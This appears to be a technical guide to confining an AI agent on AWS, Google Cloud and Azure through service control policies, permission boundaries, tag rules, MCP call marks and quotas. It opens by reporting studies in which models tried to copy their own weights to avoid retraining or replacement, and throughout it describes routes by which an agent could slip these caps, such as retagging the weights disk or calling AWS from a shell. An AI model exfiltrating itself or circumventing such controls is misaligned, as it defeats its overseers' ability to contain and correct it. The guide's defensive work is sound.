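In some older experiments, models did try to copy their own weights without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Meinke and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. Both studies used staged scenarios, so they show that a model may try this under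 particular conditions but provide little evidence about whether real cloud permissions would let it succeed.

The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because most agents have had no opportunity to copy their own weights. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT sends its requests to the developer's servers, so its weights are not in the customer's account. The opportunity exists mainly at AI developers and at companies that run a model themselves, which includes the example company if its agent uses the company's own model. A copy made in S3 could also go unnoticed under CloudTrail's default settings.

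An agent that runs on a published model may not need its owner's copy of the weights. In some of Palisade's runs, agents worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. Protecting the owner's copy does not prevent this, so the owner has to limit the agent's access to machines that could run the model.

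## Caps on permission that the agent cannot lift

A rule against GPU machines restrains an agent only as long as the agent cannot change it. OpenAI's agents became administrators of a cluster, and the intruder of November 2025 became an administrator of an AWS account. An administrator can rewrite the policies inside the account, including those on its own role. The owner therefore has to know who could remove each cap.

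AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that he expects many jobs to need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). This cap alone does little to protect the example company. Its agent began with a developer's role, so it already complies, and it can still copy the weights.

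### Session policies, boundaries and SCPs

A session policy is the narrowest cap, because it limits one set of temporary credentials. AWS recommends a fresh session for every tool call if the company controls the agent's code. That code requests credentials for the agent's role and attaches a policy that covers only what the tool needs. For a task such as "add two machines to the cluster", the policy would allow launches from the approved image but not snapshots.

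In AWS's sample code, the agent's own process requests the session, using a base role from the hosting service. This works well against a faulty tool call but is much weaker if the agent has a shell, because the agent could use the base role to start another session without the session policy. To make the cap hold, a separate program should request the session and give the agent only the resulting credentials. The role's trust policy should admit only that program, and the session policy should leave out permission to take on other roles, because a session of another role starts without the cap.

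Owners of off-the-shelf coding assistants usually can't add session policies, so the narrowest cap available to them is a permission boundary, which limits one role for as long as it stays attached. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of Shirley, a user whose boundary allows only S3, EC2 and a monitoring service. If an administrator later grants her permission to create users, she still can't create them, because her boundary doesn't include that permission. A boundary therefore limits the damage when someone widens an agent's role to fix an access-denied error.

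The boundary restricts everyone who uses the role, so an agent should not share a role with a developer. In December 2026, AWS previewed identities that let access policies distinguish between agents that share a role, but only for agents on its Kubernetes service and AgentCore, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

Anyone in the account with enough permission over identities can remove a boundary. In AWS's example of how to prevent this, an administrator named María lets Zhang create users but requires each new user to have a particular boundary. She denies him permission to edit that boundary's policy or remove a boundary from any user. If he forgets to set the boundary, AWS refuses his request. AWS notes that Zhang can still create a user with access to S3 resources that he can't reach himself. So an agent that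 is allowed to create identities effectively has every permission the required boundary allows. The company's agent does not have permission to create identities at present, and should not be given it.

SCPs are the widest of the three caps. An SCP limits every user and role in a member account, including the root user, which cannot have a permissions boundary. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a call that an SCP blocks fails even if the account's administrator grants the user every action on every resource.

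| Cap | What it covers | Who can get round or remove it | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | Anyone who can start another session of the role | 2,048 characters, plus a limit on the compressed policy and session tags together |
| Permission boundary | One role or user | Anyone in the account who may detach boundaries or edit the boundary's policy | 6,144 characters |
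| SCP | All users and roles in an account or group of accounts | The organisation's administrators | 10,240 characters, with up to ten SCPs on each account, group or root |

AWS (2026) doubled both SCP limits on 15 May, from 5,120 to 10,240 characters and from five to ten policies, so advice about fitting SCPs into the old limits is out of date. Session policies are still limited to 2,048 characters, which is enough for perhaps ten short rules. AWS can reject even a request within this limit, because it separately limits the compressed size, which is hard to predict.

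### How the caps combine for the company's agent

Suppose the company leaves the agent's broad role unchanged and adds all three caps. The session policy for a resizing task allows only launching, changing and deleting machines. The boundary also allows snapshots but denies sharing them. The SCP limits machine types and regions.

| Request during a resizing task | Role | Session policy | Boundary | SCP | Result |
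|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a small machine | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Take a snapshot of a test disk | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Fails |
| Share a snapshot with an outside account | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Fails |
| Launch a p5.48xlarge GPU machine | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Fails |
| Create a new role | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Fails |

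Suppose the agent obtains an administrator role with no boundary, in a session with no session policy. Only the SCP then limits it. The GPU launch still fails, but the agent can now share a snapshot and create a role. The SCP has to block anything the company wants to prevent even in this case.

An administrator of the agent's account cannot edit the SCP, because the SCP belongs to the organisation. The administrator can still avoid the SCP by removing the account from the organisation, unless an SCP forbids this.

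### An SCP for the agent's account

The company could write the following policy for an account that holds only the agent and its test cluster.

| Rule | What AWS refuses | Why the company wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine types | Launching anything except two small types | Keeps out large and GPU machines |
| Resizing | Changing an existing machine to any other type | Stops a small machine from becoming a large one |
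| Regions | Requests outside Frankfurt, except to global services | The company collects logs only there |
| Services | Every action outside a list of services the cluster uses | Closes SageMaker, Lambda and the other indirect routes |
| Logging | Stopping, deleting or changing CloudTrail's logs | Keeps a record of management calls |
| Sharing | Sharing snapshots or disks with other accounts | Closes the quickest route for a copy |
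| Organisation | Leaving the organisation or closing the account | Keeps the SCP in force |
| Agent's role | Changing the role, its policies or its boundary | Keeps the narrower caps in place |

In AWS's policy language, the first rule looks like this:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyClusterMachineTypes",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Condition": {
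    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["m7i.large", "m7i.xlarge"]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule denies the launch of any machine type other than the two listed, including types that AWS has not yet released. It has the same form as a rule in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*.

Denying expensive types by name is more fragile. System Initiative, which sells infrastructure software, has a sample SCP that blocks families beginning with "p" or "g", which include most of AWS's GPU machines. It misses the families with AWS's own AI chips, whose names begin with "trn" and "inf". The sample is also meant to block the larger machines of one general-purpose family with the pattern "m7i.*2xlarge", which matches the 2xlarge and 12xlarge sizes but not the 48xlarge, the largest in the family.

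The region rule needs its exception because AWS hosts global services, including IAM, in Virginia, and the rule would otherwise block the account from using them. AWS's *General examples* lists services to exempt but warns that the list may not include the latest ones.

For the logging rule, Internet2's *AWS Organizations Service Control Policies*, a community collection, has an SCP that stops an account from disabling CloudTrail. Another SCP in the collection blocks the creation of resource shares, which would cover disk sharing through Resource Access Manager, but snapshot sharing needs its own rule. If the company sends backups to another of its accounts, the sharing rule would block those transfers, and the company would have to copy the backups under a different role.

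The last rule stops a colleague or another program from widening the agent's role, but it doesn't stop an administrator from creating a second role with more permissions. The other rules therefore have to apply to the whole account.

AWS's sample region policy exempts two administrator roles by name in any account. If the agent's account lacks one of these roles, an administrator there could create it and gain the exemption. An SCP that exempts a role must therefore also deny everyone else the right to create or change that role. The company can avoid the problem by exempting no roles and changing the SCP on the rare occasions when it needs an exception.

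### Deny lists, allow lists and a new service

When an organisation turns on SCPs, AWS attaches one called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything. Owners then usually add a deny list. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* lists lower maintenance as an advantage of deny rules, because nobody has to update them when AWS adds a service. This is a serious drawback for containing an agent, because any role with broad permissions can use each new service from the day it appears.

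An owner who had denied every Bedrock action before AgentCore existed would not have blocked AgentCore, because its permissions have a separate prefix. The same denial would now also miss some calls to hosted models, which AWS lists under another prefix, bedrock-mantle.

An allow list permits only the services it names. AWS's *SCP evaluation* describes creating one by replacing the FullAWSAccess policy. AWS requires a service to be permitted at every level from the organisation's root down to the account, so an allow list at any one level is enough to exclude a service. But AWS combines permissions at the same level, so the list has no effect if someone leaves FullAWSAccess attached beside it. The company's services rule avoids this problem by denying every service except those it names, because no other policy can override a denial.

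An allow list of services still permits any new action that is added to a listed service. When AWS introduced disk clones in 2025, it put them under EC2, so any SCP that allowed all EC2 actions immediately allowed cloning too. Only an allow list of individual actions would have blocked it. Such a list is tedious to maintain for a whole account, and a missing entry can break something unexpected, but it is manageable for one agent. The company can list services in the SCP and individual actions in the agent's boundary, where a mistake affects only the agent.

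### Where SCPs do not apply, and how they lock people out

SCPs have no effect in the management account, which runs the organisation. The company should never run an agent there, because no SCP would limit it and it might be able to edit the SCPs that apply to other accounts. SCPs still apply to accounts to which the organisation has delegated administrative work.

SCPs also do not restrict service-linked roles, such as the one that launches machines for a scaling group. An agent that can edit the group's launch template could therefore bypass the machine-type rule. The agent makes that edit through an ordinary role, which SCPs do restrict, so the company can close this gap by denying the template actions in the SCP.

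An SCP does not restrict people outside the organisation either. Once the agent has opened a bucket to an outsider, the company needs a resource control policy to block the outsider's request. A new SCP also does not stop a machine that is already running.

If someone removes the FullAWSAccess SCP without replacing it, every request from the affected accounts fails. AWS strongly recommends testing an SCP before attaching it to the root of the organisation, and suggests creating a separate group and moving accounts into it one at a time or in small numbers. IAM's record of when identities last tried to use each service helps the owner decide which services must stay available. CloudTrail gives more detail, but a job that runs once a quarter is easy to miss in either record.

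Turning off SCPs to fix a lockout is risky because AWS detaches every SCP in the organisation. Turning the feature back on restores only FullAWSAccess, so someone has to reattach the rest by hand.

### The fixed policies in AWS's project accounts

AWS is releasing a simpler kind of account, called a project, to a limited number of customers. In a project, AWS manages the organisation and its SCPs. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* prints the SCPs' full text, which indicates what AWS thinks a project's own administrators should not be able to do.

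The central SCP stops everyone in the project from closing the account, leaving the organisation or accepting an invitation to another. It also stops them from creating or changing any role in a reserved group. The only exception is one AWS management role, and this exemption is sound because the role belongs to the reserved group and so has the same protection. Other SCPs block changes to billing and notifications and limit the project to the customer's chosen region and parts of two American regions, though calls to hosted models may go to any region. A resource control policy blocks callers from other organisations.

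If the customer sets a spend limit, AWS adds further SCPs as the project approaches it. These block calls to hosted models and more than a hundred actions that create resources, including launching EC2 machines and starting SageMaker training jobs. Like other deny lists, this one has gaps, since it blocks creating a scaling group but not enlarging an existing one. The block on launching EC2 machines doesn't stop the enlarged group from adding them, because it launches them under a service-linked role, which SCPs don't restrict.

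None of these policies restricts machine types in normal use or protects CloudTrail's settings, so the company would still need its own rules. Even so, a project is a better starting point for an agent than an ordinary new account.

The customer can write service control policies (SCPs) only after activating AWS's "advanced features". AWS then gives the customer control of the organisation, removes any spend limit and never reverses the change. The central SCP stays in place, but the customer can now edit it. An agent should have no access to the settings page where a customer activates these features.

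### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud divides the work of an SCP among three mechanisms. Azure has one close equivalent, and it covers less.

| Mechanism | What a rule can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud organisation policy | How resources must be set up, whoever creates them, including permitted regions, services and machine types | A limit on one agent alone. Most rules also leave existing resources as they are |
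| Google Cloud deny policy | Which principals may not use which permissions, with named exceptions | A limit on machine type or region, because its conditions test only tags on the resource. It does not support every permission |
| Google Cloud principal access boundary | Which projects, folders or organisations a set of principals may reach | Which actions they may take there. It covers only some permissions |
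| Azure Policy | Which properties a resource may have when someone creates or changes it, such as size, region or type | In general, who is asking. It does not control most reading and writing of data |

To reproduce the company's SCP on Google Cloud, an owner would use an organisation policy to restrict machine types, regions and services, and a deny policy to stop the agent from changing logs or permissions. A principal access boundary goes further than the SCP because it can confine the agent to its own project. Google then refuses the agent's request even if somebody in the weights project grants it access by mistake. The owner has to check that the boundary covers the permissions for reading storage and copying disks.

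Azure Policy works well for restricting machine sizes and regions. Because it checks the properties of resources, it cannot directly forbid the agent to create a shared access signature for stored data. It can require storage accounts to turn off key-based access, which disables signatures made with an account's key. To treat the agent differently from other callers, the owner mainly has to limit the agent's roles. Azure also has deny assignments, which block named principals, but customers mostly get these indirectly, through deployment stacks.

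On both clouds, the company should attach the rules above the project or subscription where the agent works. On Azure, for example, a subscription's owner cannot remove a policy that the company assigned to the management group above it. A company that runs agents on several clouds has to write and test these rules separately for each. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that such companies need to govern their agents as one environment, and that she doubts the industry has fully solved this.

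### A separate account for the agent

The company should move the agent and the test cluster to a separate account and leave the weights and serving machines where they are, because the test cluster is easier to rebuild elsewhere than the machines that serve customers.

The move makes a strict SCP practical. An SCP applies to everyone in the account. In a shared account, the rule against GPU machines would also stop the company from replacing a serving machine, and the services rule would stop any training on SageMaker. The company would add exemptions until the policy protected very little. In an account with only a test cluster, hardly anyone would notice the restrictions.

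It also takes the weights out of the agent's reach. The agent's snapshot permission does not cover the serving machines' disks, because they are no longer in its account. Even if the agent became an administrator of the test account, it could not copy the weights unless the account that holds them also allowed the request.

Adding a separate account mostly takes staff time. AWS does not charge for the account itself, and it lets an organisation have ten by default and will raise the limit on request. Staff have to set up networks, logs and backups a second time and arrange access to the test data. For a small cluster, that is probably a few days' work, plus some maintenance.

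Tests that need the company's own model are harder to accommodate, because if the weights account lets the cluster read the weights file, keeping the accounts separate no longer protects the file. Many tests can instead use a small public model, or send prompts to the serving machines, which return answers but not weights. An agent that helps train the model has to work where the weights are, so a separate account can keep it away from other systems but not from the weights.

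Credentials can also undo the separation. If the test account stores a password or key for the production account, an agent that finds it can act there with whatever permissions that credential grants. Before the agent starts work, the company should search the test account for such credentials and check that no old disk image or snapshot there contains a copy of the weights.

Van der Hout also advises customers to test whether a provider's controls work as intended. An administrator of the new account can test the machine-type rule in about a minute by requesting a dry-run launch of a GPU machine, which AWS should refuse.

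## Tags on resources and marks on agent calls

Until the company moves the test cluster, its agent shares an account with the serving machines. Some companies will never separate the two, because their systems depend on one another or because nobody has time for the move. In a shared account, a policy has to distinguish the agent's resources from everyone else's. On AWS, this is usually done with tags.

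### Two rules and four calls

Suppose staff tag every machine, disk and snapshot in the cluster with the key `project` and the value `test-cluster`. The company then needs two main rules. The first lets the agent create a resource only if the request includes this tag, which AWS checks with the condition key `aws:RequestTag`. The second lets the agent change a resource only if the resource already has the tag, which AWS checks with `aws:ResourceTag`. A supporting rule controls tagging.

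```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "LaunchOnlyWithProjectTag",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"
      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestTag/project": "test-cluster" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ChangeOnlyProjectResources",
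      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:StartInstances",
        "ec2:StopInstances",
        "ec2:TerminateInstances",
        "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
        "ec2:CreateSnapshot"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"
      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/project": "test-cluster" }
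      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TagOnlyAtCreation",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "ec2:CreateAction": ["RunInstances", "CreateSnapshot"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy must also allow the image, subnet and firewall rules that a launch uses. The samples in AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* do this in a separate rule without a tag condition. That rule should name the approved image, because launching from an image of a serving machine could copy the weights onto the disk of a correctly tagged machine. New snapshots need a tag rule too, and AWS's *Example IAM policies for Amazon EBS* has a sample that checks both the source disk and the new snapshot.

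These rules have to replace the agent's old EC2 permissions. AWS adds grants together, so an old permission to launch anything would still allow an untagged launch. The table shows what happens to four calls under the new rules, and what happens if the company forgets to remove the agent's old permission to edit tags.

| Call | Under the new rules | If the old tag permission remains |
|---|---|---|
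| Launch a machine without a tag | Fails, because the request lacks the project tag | Fails |
| Take a snapshot of a serving machine's disk | Fails, because the disk lacks the project tag | Fails, unless the agent retags the disk first |
| Launch a machine with the project tag | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Put the project tag on the disk that holds the weights | Fails, because the agent may tag only what it is creating | Succeeds |

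### Why the agent must not edit tags

CreateTags can overwrite existing tags as well as add new ones. An agent that has general permission to use CreateTags so that it can label backups could also put the project tag on the weight disk and then take a snapshot that the company's rules allow. When access depends on tags, this permission lets the agent extend its own access to any machine or disk in the account.

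The TagOnlyAtCreation rule closes this gap. When a launch request includes tags, AWS checks that the caller has permission to create tags as well as to launch, according to AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation*. The condition key ec2:CreateAction holds the name of the action creating the resource. A direct call to CreateTags has no such value, so the rule doesn't allow it.

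AWS also advises owners to deny CreateTags and DeleteTags explicitly when access depends on tags. Denying CreateTags outright would block the agent's tagged launch, so the company can instead deny it unless ec2:CreateAction is RunInstances or CreateSnapshot. The company can deny DeleteTags entirely, and the agent can still remove old machines, because AWS doesn't require DeleteTags to delete a tagged resource. These denials belong in the agent's permission boundary, so that a colleague who later widens the role doesn't undo them by accident.

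One of AWS's sample policies is looser than this. It lets users take snapshots only of disks tagged with their own name, but it also lets them put any tag on any snapshot in the region. A second sample lets users delete a snapshot only if it is tagged with their name. Somebody with both permissions could tag a colleague's snapshot with their own name and then delete it.

Other principals that can edit tags could also expand the agent's access. The cluster machines' role should not have CreateTags, because the agent decides what runs on those machines. A script that labels resources for the finance team could give the agent access to a serving machine by mistake.

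Even if the agent can tag resources only when it creates them, it still chooses the tag, whatever the resource contains. It could copy a snapshot of the weights and give the copy the project tag in the same request. The company therefore has to check the source of every copy as well as the result. The source of a new snapshot is a disk, while the source of a copied snapshot, or of a disk made from a snapshot, is the older snapshot.

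AWS has let owners set conditions on the source snapshot of a new disk only since January 2025, when it announced the change in *Amazon EBS now supports additional resource-level permissions for creating EBS volumes*. It added the equivalent for copied snapshots in April 2025. Policies written before these changes may check neither source. The example policy avoids this problem because it leaves out the permissions to copy snapshots and create disks. If the company gives the agent those permissions again, it should add source conditions.

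### What a rule does when the tag is missing

Staff forget tags, and some copies lose them. The effect of a missing tag depends on how someone wrote the rule.

| Rule | Effect when the tag is missing |
|---|---|
| Allow if `project` equals `test-cluster` | The rule grants nothing |
| The same rule with an "IfExists" operator, which tests the value only when there is one | The rule grants permission |
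| Deny if `project` equals `weights` | The denial does not apply |
| Deny unless `project` equals `test-cluster` | The denial applies |
| Allow a launch if every tag key in the request is on an approved list | The rule grants permission, because the request has no unapproved key |

To confine an agent, an owner should use the first or fourth form. Denying access to everything tagged `weights` protects the weights only while every copy has that tag, although it looks simpler because it doesn't affect other work.

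Snapshot copies often won't have the tag. AWS does not transfer the owner's tags from a snapshot to its copy, although the caller can add tags during or after the copying (AWS's *Copy an Amazon EBS snapshot*). The owner can't trace the copy by its source disk either, because AWS gives the copy an arbitrary source-disk identifier (AWS's *CopySnapshot*). AWS Backup, a separate backup service, generally does transfer tags from a disk to its backups (AWS's *Copy tags onto backups*), so a company that uses both methods will have a mix of tagged and untagged copies. If the policy allows access only to tagged resources, a lost tag is just an inconvenience, because the agent can't manage the copy until a member of staff tags it.

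The requirement also has to apply to RunInstances, the action that launches machines, and not only to CreateTags. AWS checks the permission to create tags only when a request contains tags, so a requirement on CreateTags alone limits which tags the agent may use but still allows it to launch machines with none.

AWS ignores capitalization in a tag's key but not in its value, so a machine with the key `Project` passes the company's rules, while one with the value `Test-Cluster` does not. If the company's inventory searches for exactly `project`, it could miss the first machine. The condition `aws:TagKeys` can enforce the key's exact spelling.

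### Operations that tag rules do not cover

Tag conditions do not work on some operations, including the calls that list machines, so the agent can still see that the serving machines exist. AWS also has no permissions for individual Reserved Instances, which are advance commitments to pay for machines at a lower price. An agent allowed to modify one can modify all of them, and it needs no tag to buy more.

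A tag requirement does not work on requests for Spot Instances, which run on AWS's spare capacity at a discount. If a launch request leaves the Spot request untagged, AWS does not evaluate the rules for the Spot request. AWS labels a policy with such a requirement "NOT SUPPORTED". The company's policy instead requires tags on the machine and its disks. The older call RequestSpotInstances is a separate action, and the agent should not have permission to use it.

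Some operations do support tags but need a separate rule. AWS has calls that read a snapshot's contents without creating a disk. Their permissions begin with `ebs`, not `ec2`, so the company's EC2 rules don't apply to them. AWS provides a sample policy that limits these calls to snapshots with a given tag, but the agent doesn't need the calls at all.

Load balancers and containers also have their own tagging permissions and conditions for tagging at creation, according to AWS's *ELB API permissions to tag resources during creation* and *Grant permission to tag resources on creation*, respectively. An owner who lets an agent create load balancers or containers has to write the tagging scheme again for that service. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists the conditions each EC2 action supports and is worth checking before granting a new action. None of these rules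 covers the weight file in S3, so the agent's permission to read every bucket needs its own restriction.

Tag rules can also block legitimate work. When CloudFormation launches a machine, it does not apply the tags in the machine's description to its disks. A policy that requires tags on disks will therefore block the launch, with an error message that mentions only a lack of authorisation. AWS's *How do I create Amazon EC2 instances through CloudFormation* recommends putting the tags in a launch template.

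### A correct tag does not prove a proper use

An AWS tag identifies the project a machine belongs to but not what the machine is doing, so a correctly tagged machine can still be misused. Tag rules also don't limit how many machines the agent can launch. The GPUs used for mining during ROME's training already belonged to the project, so a tag rule would not have prevented it.

Tags are also weaker than a separate account. An agent that became an administrator of the shared account could rewrite the tag rules or use a role that lacks them. The company could repeat the denials in an SCP, but it would have to exempt the staff and programs that maintain tags, and then protect those identities too.

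### Marks that AWS adds to an agent's calls

AWS can mark some of an agent's calls so that a policy can treat them differently from those of a person who uses the same role. Resource tags and permission boundaries don't make this distinction.

The marks depend on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to language models. An MCP server is the program that provides the tools and makes the calls. AWS runs several such servers for its customers, including the AWS MCP Server, which can call more than 15,000 AWS APIs.

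When a request goes through one of these managed servers, AWS adds two condition keys before sending it to the service concerned:

- aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true for a request that came through any managed server.
- aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains the server's name, such as eks-mcp.amazonaws.com for the one that handles Kubernetes.

The caller can't forge either key. The company could use the first to stop an assistant from sharing snapshots while leaving the developer free to do so:

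```json
{
  "Sid": "NoSnapshotSharingThroughMCP",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

AWS also publishes an SCP that denies every action through its managed servers. Owners who blocked these servers by denying the separate permissions that earlier versions used, such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp, should check their policies, because AWS says those denials no longer have any effect.

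A company that runs its own MCP server has to add the mark itself, by changing the server's code to attach session tags when the server assumes a role. Session tags are key-value labels that stay with the temporary credentials, and policies can check them with `aws:PrincipalTag`. For example, the server could add `AccessType=AI`, and a policy could deny snapshot sharing to any session with that tag. Whoever starts the session chooses its tags, so the mark is only as reliable as the server's code. The server should therefore run where the agent can't change it.

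Marked calls can also be harder to find in the logs. AWS classifies the calls that its managed servers make as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. AWS's example is a file read, which is a data event however the agent makes it, so the example doesn't show how a machine launch would be logged. The company should test whether its log records a launch made through the server before relying on it.

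### Calls from a shell carry no mark

AWS says the main limit of these marks is that an agent with a command shell can call AWS directly, using the credentials on the developer's computer. The request never reaches the MCP server, so it has neither the managed server's keys nor the session tags that a self-managed server would have added. A policy that denies snapshot sharing through MCP would block the agent's request through the server but not the same request from the shell. For direct calls, AWS relies on narrow permissions, permissions boundaries and SCPs, and suggests removing the shell from agents that don't need it.

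An owner can reverse the rule and allow an action only if the call has the mark. A direct call then gets no permission, whoever makes it. AWS's sample policy for Kubernetes operations blocked developers' direct calls unintentionally. It was meant to stop the AWS MCP Server from performing operations that belong to the Kubernetes server, so it denied them unless aws:CalledViaAWSMCP identified the Kubernetes server. A developer's direct call doesn't have that key, so the policy denied it too. AWS later limited the denial to requests that came through an MCP server.

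Giving the company's agent its own role works better than marking its calls, because the role's limits also cover calls from a shell. AWS recommends permanently tagging such roles, for instance with `Usage=Agent`, so that a central team can find them and check that each has a boundary. The remaining danger is that the agent finds and uses a developer's credentials on the same computer. Marks are most useful where staff insist on sharing a role with an assistant, though they are better at preventing accidents than at stopping an agent that is looking for another way to make the call.

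### Does the mark survive a function call?

Pico argues in *AWS marked the agent traffic* that the mark disappears when an agent triggers a serverless function. In Pico's example, a policy denies file deletion through MCP but allows the agent to run a function through the MCP server, and that function deletes the file. Pico is promoting a product meant to fill gaps in AWS's controls, so the claim needs checking against AWS's documentation.

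The documentation supports it, although it doesn't discuss this case. According to AWS, the two keys are present when an MCP service uses a principal's credentials to call another service, which describes the call that starts the function. The function's code then runs under the function's own role. Its request to delete the file involves neither the MCP service nor the agent's credentials, so nothing in AWS's definition would put the mark on that request.

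AWS services do pass on the caller's identity in other cases, depending on whose credentials the next request uses. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of a role that downloads an encrypted file from S3. S3 calls the key service to decrypt the file on the role's behalf, and AWS checks the role's permissions at both services.

| Who makes the request | Whose permissions AWS checks | Managed-server mark | Session tag |
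|---|---|---|---|
| A managed MCP server, for the agent | The agent's | Present | Present if the agent's session has one |
| The agent, from a shell | Those of the credentials in the shell | Absent | Absent, unless those credentials came from a tagged session |
| A service that forwards the agent's identity | The agent's | Not specified by AWS | Present if the agent's session has one |
| Code in a function, under the function's role | The function's | Absent | The agent's tag is absent |

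The last row also applies to a machine, build or training job that runs under its own role. Pico recommends a matching denial on any such role, whether or not the request carries the mark. The company should therefore not let the agent run any function whose role can read or share the weights. It can also deny marked requests to run functions, except for a short list with reviewed code and roles. The agent must not be able to change the functions on that list.

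## Quotas as a limit on how much an agent can acquire

Neither the tag rules nor the SCP's machine-type rule limits how many machines the company's agent can launch, because AWS evaluates each request separately, without counting the machines already running.

Quotas limit how many machines an account can run. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch fails if it would take the account over its processor limit in that region. The limit applies no matter who makes the request, and the count includes machines that staff or administrators launch and those that a scaling group adds, which the SCP doesn't restrict. An agent that became an administrator of the account would still be subject to the quota, at least until it got AWS to raise it.

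AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* explains that AWS maintains quotas to keep its services available and to stop customers from accidentally creating more than they need. The second purpose also applies to an agent that creates too much by mistake, although AWS did not design quotas to contain anyone.

### What the quotas count

EC2 quotas limit the number of virtual CPUs (vCPUs), the units of processing power in which AWS rents out machines. An m7i.xlarge, the larger of the two machine types in the company's SCP, has four vCPUs. Each group of machine families has its own quota in each region, and only running machines count toward it.

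AWS's pages list different default quotas. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives 5 vCPUs for ordinary machines and 0 for the GPU families and AWS's own AI chips. *Amazon EC2 FAQs* gives 1,152 vCPUs for ordinary machines and 128 for each of the main GPU families, but adds that new accounts may start lower. The lower figures are probably right for a new account, and an older account may have far more. The owner should check the quotas that apply in each region.

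With a GPU quota of 0, nobody in the account can launch a GPU machine on EC2 until AWS approves an increase. Even a quota of 128 vCPUs is too low for a p5.48xlarge, which has 192.

Spot Instances have separate quotas, with the same low defaults of 5 and 0 in AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*. SageMaker also has its own quotas for each machine type and each use. A customer's post on AWS's forum, *Request for Increase in 'ml.r5.4xlarge' Instance Limit for Notebook Instance*, quotes an error that gives a limit of 0 for notebooks on that machine type. A list from AWS Fundamentals has 325 quotas for the data service DataZone alone, and the examples it shows are all for notebooks on particular machine types.

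A processor quota does not limit calls to hosted models. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its EC2 machines and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day by calling Claude through Bedrock. Bedrock limits requests and tokens (pieces of text) per minute, but a limit high enough for a busy application can still allow a large bill within a day.

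In December 2026, AWS announced a tool better suited to limiting what an agent can acquire. Its Bedrock Gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches the model, according to Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*. The owner would presumably also have to deny the agent direct access to the models, so that it couldn't bypass the gateway.

Google Cloud sets quotas for each project, mostly by region, and counts GPUs separately from processors. It also has a quota on the total number of GPUs across all regions. In a project that needs no GPUs, an owner can keep this quota at zero after checking that it covers the newest GPU models. Azure sets quotas for each subscription and region, and a launch must fit within both the quota for the machine's family and the quota for all processors in the region. Both clouds have separate quotas for managed machine-learning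 jobs.

### The worst case

The most that an agent could run at one time is the sum of the quotas over every region and service still open to it:

C = Σᵣ Σₛ q(r, s)

Here, r stands for each open region, s for each open service, and q(r, s) for the quota of that service in that region. If a quota is measured in machines, the owner has to convert it to vCPUs first.

Suppose the test cluster uses 12 m7i.xlarge machines at its busiest, or 48 vCPUs. A quota of 64 vCPUs leaves some room for growth, but it applies to each region separately, so the agent could use 64 vCPUs in every open region.

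| What is open to the agent | Sum | vCPUs at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt only | 64 | 64 |
| 17 regions | 17 × 64 | 1,088 |
| 17 regions, with a Spot quota of 64 in each | 17 × (64 + 64) | 2,176 |
| 17 regions with the FAQ's default for ordinary machines | 17 × 1,152 | 19,584 |

Blocking 16 of the 17 regions with the SCP's region rule cuts the worst case from 1,088 vCPUs to 64 without affecting the cluster. Halving the quota instead would leave a worst case of 544 vCPUs and stop the cluster from reaching its normal size.

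The formula gives the amount at one moment and doesn't limit how long the machines run. An agent that keeps 64 vCPUs busy for 30 days uses 46,080 vCPU-hours without ever exceeding the quota. The quota therefore caps the rate of spending, but the total depends on when somebody stops the machines.

### The DN42 bill

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

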